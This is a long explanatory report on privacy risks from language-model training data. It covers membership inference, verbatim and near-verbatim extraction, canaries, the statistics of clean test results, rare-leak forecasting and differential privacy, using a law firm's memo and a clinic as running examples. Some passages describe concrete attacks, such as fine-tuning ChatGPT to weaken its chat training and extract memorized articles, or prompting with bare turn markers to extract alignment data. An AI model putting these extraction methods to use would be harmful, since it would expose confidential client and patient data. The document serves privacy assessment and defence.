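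In the position paper *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) criticise the field, including Hayes's study, for still relying on accuracy and AUC, and ask researchers to report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1 percent or lower. The request is sound, but Carlini and others made it five years earlier, and the paper adds no new experiments. Baidoo and Diboo also wrongly describe Hayes's members and non-members as chosen after training, when they were separated at random beforehand. Their proposed metric combines five signals into one score and averages it over all the texts tested, so it would also hide the clinic's ten exposed patients.

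### How much one reading leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest measurement on a modern model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has published its data and training recipe. They first assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The developer's own model, trained on the same data without the inserted documents, gave them a nearly identical model for comparison.

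For documents new to the model, a single pass of training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 percent on average. In 85.4 percent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its twin. But individual documents varied so much that, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the standard comparison with the twin identified only 3.8 percent of the documents that were in the training data. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised this to 8.8 percent.

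No real attacker has the twin, so the table shows how the attack weakens with poorer comparisons. The last column gives the number of matched pairs an investigator would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
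|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best | Not reported |
| The model as published before its last stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column matters for a law firm because a client's file is a collection of documents. An attacker who cannot tell whether the model trained on one Halden memo might be able to tell whether it trained on the Halden file, given several dozen of its documents and comparable documents from other matters. Repeated copies in the training data also help the attacker. For academic papers, the share of members caught rose from 6 percent with one copy to 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight, though the last two figures are based on about a hundred pairs each.

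Detection also depended heavily on the kind of text. When the researchers set a separate cutoff for each source, they detected 52 percent of short posts from a question-and-answer site and 5.5 percent of academic papers. A clinic's notes are probably more like the posts, since they are often short and formulaic.

### Attacks that need no retraining

An outsider who can't train reference models has to get more information from the tested model's own predictions. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) examines how the loss changes from token to token. A confident prediction of "Potter" after "Harry" is better evidence of memorization at the start of a passage than after several mentions of Harry Potter, when it proves little. The attack combines measures of how quickly the loss falls, how much it fluctuates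 and how repetitive the text is.

According to Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a summary of the work presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, the attack had a true-positive rate of 32.00 percent on academic papers, compared with 20.11 percent for earlier attacks. Both figures are for the model Pythia 2.8B at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Testing 1,000 papers took about 38 minutes on one graphics processor.

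These figures are much higher than Banaei's, and they probably don't carry over to other models and texts. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, using members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by a version of the context-aware attack and by one of the oldest and simplest methods, which compares a text's loss with its size after ordinary file compression.

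If members and non-members are not carefully matched, a test can tell them apart without detecting membership. In one popular benchmark, the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from 2023 or later. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a classifier that identified 94.7 percent of the members, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, by recognising old articles and without using the language model. Shi and others found that the AUC of some attacks changed by up to 0.42 when they deliberately used mismatched groups.

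Fine-tuned models are easier targets because the attacker can often download the original model and use it as the reference. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) slide short windows along the text and count how many of them the fine-tuned model predicts better than the original does. Averaged over eleven datasets, this identified 14.6 percent of the fine-tuning documents at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the best earlier attack.

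The Halden memo shows why testing short windows can help. If training raised the probability of the figure from one in a million to 0.48 and changed nothing else in a 600-token memo, the memo's average loss would fall by only 0.022. Banaei measured almost exactly this average effect for a single reading, and it was too small to identify most documents. Over a three-token window containing the figure, the average loss would fall by more than 4. A test of whole documents can therefore miss a model that outputs the one confidential fact in nearly half of attempts.

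### What a flagged text is worth

Even a respectable attack produces mostly false alarms if members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 texts, of which 1 in 100 was in the training data. The attack has a true-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged text has a chance of 10 in 109, or about 9 percent, of being a member. In general, if p is the share of members among the texts tested:

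chance that a flagged text is a member = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Here TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recommends this weighting because members are usually a small part of the population. In Banaei's experiment, a flagged document had a 79 percent chance of being a member when members made up half of the candidates, 17 percent when they made up 5 percent, and 0.8 percent when they made up 0.2 percent. If the attack in the example had a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, about 91 percent of the texts it flagged would be members.

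Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found similar problems with LiRA itself on image and shopping data. They trained the target models with standard precautions against overfitting and had the attacker set cutoffs without knowing which candidates were members. Under these conditions, the share of flagged candidates that were actually members often fell well below the near-perfect level of earlier evaluations, especially when at most 10 percent of all candidates were members.

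Low precision should only partly reassure the clinic, because the 1-in-100 figure applies to an attacker who tests strangers. An employer might already think there is a 50 percent chance (p = 0.5) that a particular employee attends the clinic. For that employer, the same flag raises the chance to 91 percent.

### Why these attacks can't prove training on a given text

Someone who accuses a developer of training on a document has to convince a third party that a positive test result isn't a false alarm. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for a commercial model. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the test would flag the document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate requires retraining the model, perhaps many times, and outsiders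 have neither the training data nor the money to do so.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate in other ways, and Zhang and others find a flaw in each.

**Later texts as non-members.** A newspaper could test the model on its own articles published after training ended. But as with the Wikipedia benchmark, newer articles differ in topic and style, so they don't show how the model would behave on the older article if it hadn't been trained on it.

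One method compares articles published just before and just after the training cutoff, which are more alike than articles published further apart. But the official cutoff date may be wrong, and the developer may have collected a newspaper's articles a year earlier, in which case none of the articles being tested were in the training data. The method also can't be used for older articles.

**Unpublished drafts.** An author could check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published text than to drafts nobody else saw. But after publication, other people write about the text, and the model may have trained on what they wrote. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it trained on reviews and fan pages.

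Banaei's results support the first objection. Academic papers that never entered the training data still became more predictable after the model trained on other papers, and the gain was larger than the effect of membership itself. In a comparison of 13 such papers with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly declared the papers members in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Rezaei and Liu (2022) also point out in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often flag texts that merely resemble a member, and that an accused company could use this to discredit the evidence before a judge or jury.

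The objection also limits the matched-control test that Cooper and colleagues use, which is valid only if the controls are interchangeable with the text under test. Zhang and others accept the verbatim extraction of a long passage as proof that it was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, unpredictable passage by chance. This proof is unavailable for most confidential files, which contain short secrets that the model may never output.

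The argument is convincing for commercial models, but it doesn't apply to a firm that trains its own model. The firm knows what went into the model. It can toss a coin to decide which of its files to hold back, as Banaei did, and can usually repeat a small fine-tuning run. It can then measure the test's error rates, at least for that model and that kind of file.

### Planting a random secret

An outsider can also make the false-positive rate measurable by acting before the training happens. The owner of the data picks a canary at random from a large set of possible strings, and inserts it into a document. After training, the owner ranks all the possible strings by how well the model predicts them. Zhang and colleagues prove a simple limit for a test that claims membership when the true canary is among the top k of the N strings:

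false-positive rate ≤ k / N

If a model never trained on a canary chosen at random from N possible strings, it has no information about the choice, so the canary ranks among the model's k most probable strings with probability at most k/N. For example, a firm could give the Halden memo a random nine-digit reference number. There are a billion possible numbers, so a test that flags the memo when its number ranks among the model's thousand most probable has a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. The test doesn't require retraining the model or finding matched controls.

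The guarantee depends on the number being truly random and on nobody repeating it elsewhere. A settlement figure wouldn't qualify, because it isn't random and other documents may mention it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) applies the idea to court evidence and also requires that human readers not notice the canary. Zhang and others also accept a related method in which the owner watermarks the text itself by using a secret random key to favour certain words.

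A canary can't help with a memo that is already in a model's training data without one. It proves only that the model trained on text containing the canary, not that the model memorized the confidential parts of the same document. Auditors also use planted canaries to check claims of differential privacy.

### The most exposed record

Developers can answer weak accusations by arguing that membership can't be proved, but this does little for the people in the data, because an insurer or a blackmailer doesn't need evidence that would satisfy a judge. The EDPB's test for anonymity protects every individual, so a clinic can't rely on an overall AUC of 0.6. It has to find its most exposed patients and report the attack's true-positive rate for them separately, at a low false-positive rate. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits how well any such attack can work against any single record.

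Testing one trained model isn't enough to find those patients. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on models that differed only in random details of their training, and at very low false-positive rates it flagged quite different records each time. Ranking the records by likelihood ratio gave more stable results, though the very top of the ranking still changed from run to run. If a clinic deletes the few records flagged in one run and retrains, the new model may expose different patients.

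## What a test that finds nothing proves

An assessor may run every test described so far on the firm's model and find no leak. The firm would like to show its clients this result as evidence that their secrets are safe. How much the result proves depends on how many attempts the assessor made and how closely they resemble the attempts other people will make later.

### How much zero leaks can rule out

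Suppose a prompt makes the model output the Halden figure in a share p of its answers. The chance that n independent attempts all miss it is again (1 − p)ⁿ, so a leaky model can pass a short test by luck. Statisticians therefore report the largest p that would still produce a clean test 5 percent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3/n shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true leak rate were above 3/n, a test of size n would have caught at least one leak more than 95 percent of the time. An assessor who wants 99 percent confidence has to use 4.6/n instead.

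| Clean attempts | Highest leak rate the result still allows | Leaks at that rate, with a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

If a test finds no leaks, the true rate may be zero. But a provider that has tested 10,000 queries without a leak and serves a million a day can't rule out 300 leaks a day. To certify a rate no higher than one in a billion, the assessor would need about three billion attempts without a leak. For a single prompt, that would take about five weeks at a thousand attempts a second and cost about $600,000 at a couple of hundred dollars per million queries.

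The attempts also have to be independent. Under greedy decoding, 10,000 repetitions of a prompt count as one attempt. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried eight times to extract each of 145 training sequences and got no exact match. Treating these as 1,160 independent attempts would give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent. But whatever makes a sequence easy or hard to extract affects all eight attempts on it, so they counted only the 145 sequences and reported a limit of 2.51 percent, using a slightly stricter version of the formula.

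### Reading the probability from the model

An assessor with the model's weights can avoid most of this sampling, because running a passage through the model once gives the probability of generating it, even when that probability is one in a billion. Hayes and colleagues checked such calculations by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The true text appeared about as often as the computed probabilities implied.

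But each reading covers only one text and one prompt. Another wording, such as "four hundred and eighteen thousand", needs its own reading. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens. Sampling real users' queries covers prompts the assessor would never have thought of, but it can't detect very small probabilities.

### Other prompts and other surroundings

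Cooper and colleagues argue that when one extraction procedure finds no memorized text, that is no evidence about what another procedure would find. The two procedures may differ only in the text that comes before the prompt.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* measures this with 50,000 passages of web text and three open chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights. For each passage, the researchers computed the probability that the model would continue a prefix with the true next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as exposed if this probability was above about one in nine million. They tested each prefix alone, after the most closely related document in a collection of 67,655, and after the least related one. Many business chatbots similarly add documents from a search to the user's question.

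With 32-token prefixes, Llama 3 8B exposed 116 passages from the prefix alone and 95 after a related document. The reported overlap between the two groups implies that only 88 passages were in both, so 7 new ones appeared after the related document even though the total fell, because 28 others disappeared. After an unrelated document, 13 new ones appeared. A test using prefixes alone would have missed all of these new passages. Added documents mattered less with 128-token prefixes, where the groups overlapped by more than 90 percent.

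The chance that a model would reproduce a particular passage could change enormously with the text that came before the prompt. Given three lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 8B had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of writing the next lines. When a web discussion about a word for someone who loves silence came first, the chance rose to about one in 6,700. Earlier text could also lower the chance. Boilerplate from a business directory had a 5.7 percent chance of appearing after its prefix alone, and practically none when a question about plotting statistics came before the prefix. Putting the prefix inside the markers that separate a user's turn from the chatbot's also greatly lowered measured memorization in all three models.

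### Leaks that the comparison misses

A null result also depends on what the assessor counts as a match. In Zhang, Shang and Li's test of 145 sequences, the unmodified model produced no exact matches either. But for 54 percent of the sequences, at least one of the model's eight outputs shared half or more of its tokens with the original.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote questions and answers much like those its developer had used in the last stages of training. They compared 100,000 outputs with that training data by counting character edits, and almost none passed the usual cut-off for an approximate match. They then used an embedding model to compare the texts by meaning. By what they call a conservative estimate, counting edits had missed at least nine tenths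 of the extractable data.

In one example, OLMo reproduced an arithmetic question with its correct answer and working, but changed several of the wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, although the edit-based similarity was 0.699, below the cut-off of 0.9. The tenfold estimate is less certain than a count of exact matches, because the researchers chose the embedding cut-off by inspecting examples, and two maths questions can resemble each other without memorization.

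Like near-verbatim matching, embeddings would probably count the Halden sentence as a match even if it contained the wrong figure. The assessor should search the outputs for the correct figure, in digits, in words and rounded, and use embeddings for confidential information that has no fixed wording, such as a client's negotiating strategy.

Blocking exact copies can make this problem worse. Zhang, Shang and Li's method tries to stop a model from reciting memorized text by changing its internal signals as it writes. A mild setting cut exact reproduction by Pythia 2.8B from 53.5 to 24.8 percent of test sequences, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7 to 35.6 percent. They caution that similarity in meaning doesn't by itself show a leak. Still, a test for exact copies would show a larger improvement than a client would experience.

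A model may also leak text from a document other than the one in the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* describes a test in which the researchers gave three open models the first 50 tokens of training documents and searched the entire training data for matches to the outputs. Between 9.0 and 13.6 percent of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. Only 1.0 to 2.2 percent reproduced the true continuation of the document in the prompt, so most of the long copies came from other documents. An assessor who prompts with the Halden memo and compares the output only with that memo could miss a passage from another client's file.

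### Exposed records that an average hides

Some records are much more exposed than others, and a random sample can easily miss them. Zhang, Shang and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a set of maths problems mixed with 100 fictional customer records, each with an email address, a phone number and an account number. They asked the model for every record and counted those that came out in full:

| Copies of each record in the training data | Records extracted in full | Email addresses extracted |
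|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 3 | 77 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| 8 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Suppose 100 of a firm's 10,000 clients have files that appear three times in the training data. If the firm's model behaved like this one, about 77 clients would be exposed. An assessor who tested 100 clients at random would miss every exposed client 46 percent of the time, and could then say only that at most 3 percent of clients, or 300, were exposed. Testing the 100 clients with repeated files would reveal the problem. The assessor should therefore group files by risk factor, mainly the number of copies, and apply the 3/n rule to each group separately.

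Long copies are similarly rare in ordinary answers. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots everyday writing tasks and searched a large copy of the web for word-for-word matches with the answers. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. At that rate, someone who checked 1,000 answers would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no 1,000-character copy. A service that wrote a million answers a day would send out about 100 answers containing one. Prompts that encouraged creativity lowered the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional very long copies.

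### Forecasting rare leaks from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave at a scale too large to test. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted output, even if that output never appeared in testing. Then they extrapolate the trend among the prompts with the highest probabilities to that larger scale.

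Suppose an assessor tries 1,000 prompts on the firm's model. The most dangerous 1 percent each have at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the Halden figure, and the single worst has a one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent is 6 for the worst of 100 prompts and 5 for the worst of 1,000, so it was divided by 1.2. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.2 again, which gives 4.17 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 3.47 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast for a deployment of 100,000 prompts is therefore that the worst one leaks the figure about once in 3,000 attempts, although no prompt in the test came near that rate. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, and justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

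They also forecast the combined risk from many prompts, each tried once:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent.

The experiments tested whether Claude models would help make chemical or biological weapons, or choose power-seeking answers. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts underestimated the worst prompt 34 percent of the time. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide where to look, but a confidentiality guarantee can't rely on a limit that is too low a third of the time.

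The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that nobody adapts their prompts to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Memorized text may fit the assumptions less well than dangerous instructions do. Placing one document before the Keats lines made them about 250,000 times as likely, and a trend fitted to ordinary prompts would probably not predict such a jump.

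Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful answers, then using rare-event statistics to estimate their probability for one fixed query. Small changes to the query changed the estimates considerably. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

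Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare answers using only a chat window. They generate random prompts by a fixed recipe, keep a fixed share that gave the most extreme answers, generate variations on those, and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. In their experiments on overlong and repetitive answers, as few as 200 attempts were enough. But the estimate depends on the recipe, and they warn against reading it as a rate for real users. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as answers approach the target, and a secret of three tokens offers few intermediate steps.

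### The case that tests exaggerate the risk

Most training text is hard to extract, even with a determined effort. In the study of 50,000 web passages, only 1.3 percent could be extracted from Llama 3 8B by prompting it with 128 tokens of the original, even counting passages that would take millions of attempts to obtain. A client who reads that a model "memorizes its training data" may think far more can be extracted.

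Ordinary users also don't type the first 50 tokens of a confidential memo. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* prompted three models with everyday sentences, and 0.4 to 0.9 percent of the outputs contained a 50-token copy of training text. The rate was 1.4 to 2.8 percent for sentences on subjects close to the training data and 9.0 to 13.6 percent for real training prefixes. So a prefix test probably overstates the danger for a firm that worries mainly about an associate stumbling on another client's figure.

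In the same experiment, OLMo 3 32B produced a 50-token copy in 41.4 percent of its outputs when given no prompt. Most of the long copies were code and coding exercises, which are harmless. But the smaller Comma model also reproduced passages that occur only once in its training data, and did so slightly more often without a prompt than with a training prefix. The paper concludes that a low rate for one kind of input doesn't guarantee a low rate for another, and that a low score doesn't show that any particular document is safe. The researchers tested only base models, so the rates for chatbots could be higher or lower.

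In *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026), three commercial chatbots wrote 300 stories and pieces of advice, and none of these solved a problem by supernatural means or unexplained coincidence. When Shigemura asked directly for such solutions, the chatbots supplied them in 80 to 87 percent of attempts. The study was small, used one annotator, and did not test memorization, but it shows that chatbots can leave something out of 300 ordinary answers and still usually produce it on request.

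The most realistic test of ordinary use has the new model write the next answer in real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran this test on ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. Most of their forecasts of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one was too low by a factor of 21. They set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent, which is the rate the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations with no failures. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Their sample left out business accounts, the programming interface and conversations with attached files, where a law firm's confidential material would mostly be.

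### Results go out of date

The EDPB treats resistance to today's best-known attacks as evidence about those attacks only, and tests of chatbots support this. Cooper recounts that chat models seldom output training data under the standard extraction tests, so an assessor who used only those tests would have found no problem. Researchers then used OpenAI's public interface to fine-tune ChatGPT, which weakened the training that makes it behave like a chatbot, and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles it had already memorized.

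Fine-tuning can expose a memorized secret even when the fine-tuning data is unrelated to it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned commercial models on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels, and the models then reproduced text from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on simple synthetic stories produced almost no long copies. The researchers attribute the difference to overlap between Woolf's novels and the models' original training data. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model should therefore also test the model after fine-tuning it on ordinary literary or business text.

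Further training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorized. The Danish model DFM Decoder was made by training Comma on 30 billion more tokens, a third of them from the original collection. The share of outputs with a 50-token copy from that collection fell only from 13.6 to 11.4 percent. A firm that finds a leak therefore can't assume that further training has fixed it.

### What makes a clean result stronger

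An assessor who has the model's weights can test it without its chat formatting and compute exact probabilities, and both methods reveal leaks that don't show up in a chat window. The assessor still needs to check the outputs against all the confidential files, and should repeat the measurements with the instructions and retrieved documents that the finished product will add.

The firm can check whether its test is able to find leaks by adding fictional client records to the training data, in the same format and with the same numbers of copies as the real files, and running the same test on them. If the test finds most of the planted records that appear three times but no real ones, the clean result is some evidence against leaks. If it also misses records planted eight times, the test itself may be too weak. This check measures missed leaks, the more serious error for a firm that has promised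 secrecy. The fictional records have to be as predictable as the real ones, because a random account number may be harder or easier to extract than a settlement figure.

The report should name an attacker and the number of queries they can send, since these determine how small a probability has to be. Suppose the firm wants to protect the Halden figure against a former employee who can send 10,000 queries, and accepts a one in 1,000 chance that the figure comes out. Each query may then have at most a one in 10 million chance of producing it. Showing this by sampling would take 30 million attempts per prompt without the figure appearing. An assessor with the weights can calculate the probability once per prompt, and so can check thousands of prompts that the employee might try.

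Every result also needs a date for the next test. The firm should retest sooner if it updates the model, gives new people access to it, or learns of an attack that the assessor didn't try.

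## What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so its limit on leakage applies to every prompt and every attack, whereas a test covers only the prompts and attacks tried. The limit can be strict or too loose to be useful, depending on two numbers, epsilon and delta, and on how much of the training data counts as one unit.

### The definition

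Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains the Halden memo. Training involves chance, so each set could lead to many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. An outcome can be anything that depends on the finished model, such as a former employee naming the right figure after querying the model for a month. Training on the memo can multiply the chance of that outcome by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the memo, whatever the memo contains, and even if the attacker knows every other training document.

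Differential privacy makes the same comparison as counterfactual memorization, but it limits how large the difference can be, and the limit holds for the worst possible document instead of an average one.

The guarantee still holds if people later compress the model, fine-tune it on other text, search its weights or do anything else that doesn't involve going back to the training data. But it weakens with repeated training on the same data, because the epsilons add up. If a firm trains a new model on the same files every quarter, each with an epsilon of 2, the combined epsilon for someone who has all four models is 8. More careful accounting gives a somewhat smaller total.

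Delta has to be tiny, because a procedure that published every training document with probability delta, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) recommends a delta no larger than one divided by the number of training examples. For a firm with 10,000 documents, a delta of one in 10,000 would add 100 in a million to the limit for the Halden figure. To protect short secrets, a firm should choose a delta far below the chance of guessing them.

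### How private training works

To train a model with differential privacy, developers almost always use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each small step of ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight so that the model predicts that example better. An unusual memo can have a very large gradient and shift the weights strongly towards predicting it.

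DP-SGD limits that pull and then hides what remains of it:

1. Build the batch by including each training example at random, with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient for each example and measure its length. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, scale the gradient down to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
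4. Adjust the weights using the noisy sum.
5. Repeat for T steps, and calculate the total epsilon for a chosen delta.

After clipping, the Halden memo can shift the sum by at most C. With a noise multiplier of 1, random noise typically shifts the sum by about C in any given direction, so an attacker can't confidently tell whether the memo was in the batch. The memo is also absent from most batches, and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

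Hayes and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the total:

ε ≈ q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / σ

Training for four times as many steps roughly doubles epsilon, and doubling the noise roughly halves it. In practice, developers use accounting software that gives tighter bounds on epsilon.

The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step. A firm normally releases only the final model, which may leak less, but researchers have proved this only in special cases.

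Noise also makes the model worse. The developer can reduce the damage with very large batches, because the useful part of the sum grows with the number of examples while the noise stays the same size. Larger batches take much more computing power.

### From epsilon to the chance of a leak

If the outcome in the definition is "the attacker names the secret", the inequality becomes a limit on extraction:

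chance of recovering the secret ≤ e^ε × blind-guess chance + δ

The blind-guess chance is an attacker's best chance of success with a model that never trained on the memo. The table leaves out delta on the assumption that it is negligible.

| Epsilon | e^ε | Limit for the Halden figure (guessable once in a million) | Limit for a secret guessable once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 0.27% |
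| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 55 in a million | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% | None |

An epsilon of 2 therefore meets the target of "at most ten in a million, for any prompt". No number of failed attacks could prove that a model meets this target. The guarantee is also stronger than a limit of ten in a million per model answer, which an attacker could defeat by repeating queries. The differential privacy limit applies to the attacker's final guess, after any number of queries. If the attacker can try 1,000 different figures, the chance of a correct blind guess rises to one in 1,000 and the limit to 0.74 percent.

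The probability accounts for randomness in both training and the attack. A training run could still produce a model that reveals the figure to anyone who asks, but at an epsilon of 2 this could happen in at most about 7 in a million runs.

The weakest part of the calculation is the blind-guess chance. One in a million is right only if all six-digit figures are equally likely, but 418,250 is a multiple of 250, and only about 4,000 of those are below a million. An attacker who expects a multiple of 250 starts with a one in 4,000 chance, which raises the limit to 0.18 percent at an epsilon of 2 and 75 percent at 8. Differential privacy doesn't limit what the attacker already knows, so the assessor should estimate the blind-guess chance for a well-informed attacker, such as the other side's insurer.

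### The limit on membership inference

The same inequality limits how well anyone can tell whether the memo was in the training data:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At an epsilon of 2, a membership test with a 1 percent false-positive rate can identify at most about 7.4 percent of the members of the training set. At an epsilon of 8, the limit is 99.97 percent, which guarantees almost no protection.

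The limit of 7.4 percent applies even to the clinic's most exposed patient, whom an attacker might otherwise identify almost every time. Banaei's best test detected only slightly more, 8.8 percent of documents, in an ordinary model trained on them once, but that was an average, and some kinds of document were far easier to detect.

An employer who already thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an employee attends the clinic could become up to 88 percent sure with an epsilon of 2, or up to 73 percent sure with an epsilon of 1. Hayes and colleagues consider an epsilon of about 1 necessary for meaningful protection against membership inference. A firm that cares only about the contents of its files can often accept a higher epsilon.

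### Why a single epsilon can exaggerate the risk

A training procedure satisfies a family of guarantees, with a different delta for each epsilon. Developers usually publish one pair, and limits calculated from that pair alone can be much looser than limits calculated from the full family. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. The full analysis shows that a membership test with a 10 percent false-positive rate can identify at most 61 percent of the training set's members. The limit calculated from only the epsilon at a delta of 10⁻⁵ is 99.95 percent.

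Comparing epsilons at different deltas is also misleading. Gomez and colleagues show that a procedure with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

They recommend publishing a different number, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. It compares the attacker's task to deciding which of two bell curves, with centres μ standard deviations apart, a single measurement came from. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the limit is

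true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that this also limits the recovery of a secret, with the chance of guessing the secret blind replacing the false-positive rate. An epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a μ of about 1.2. A one-in-a-million event lies 4.75 standard deviations below the centre of the curve. Moving it up by 1.2 standard deviations limits the chance of recovering the Halden figure to about 190 in a million, instead of 3,000. For a secret guessable once in 1,000, the limit is about 3 percent, whereas the single epsilon-delta pair gave no useful limit.

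These lower figures apply only if the training procedure closely follows the Gaussian curve. Gomez and colleagues found an almost exact match for several large image classifiers and for the procedure behind the 2020 US census, and their software can check other cases. A firm that buys a model trained with differential privacy should ask the provider for μ or the full curve.

A single epsilon can make a privacy guarantee look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau published an epsilon of 19.61 for one set of population counts, which by itself would allow a nearly perfect attack. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the original guarantee is as strong as an epsilon of 4.25. An attacker could then identify at most about 70 percent of members, which is a weak but meaningful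 limit.

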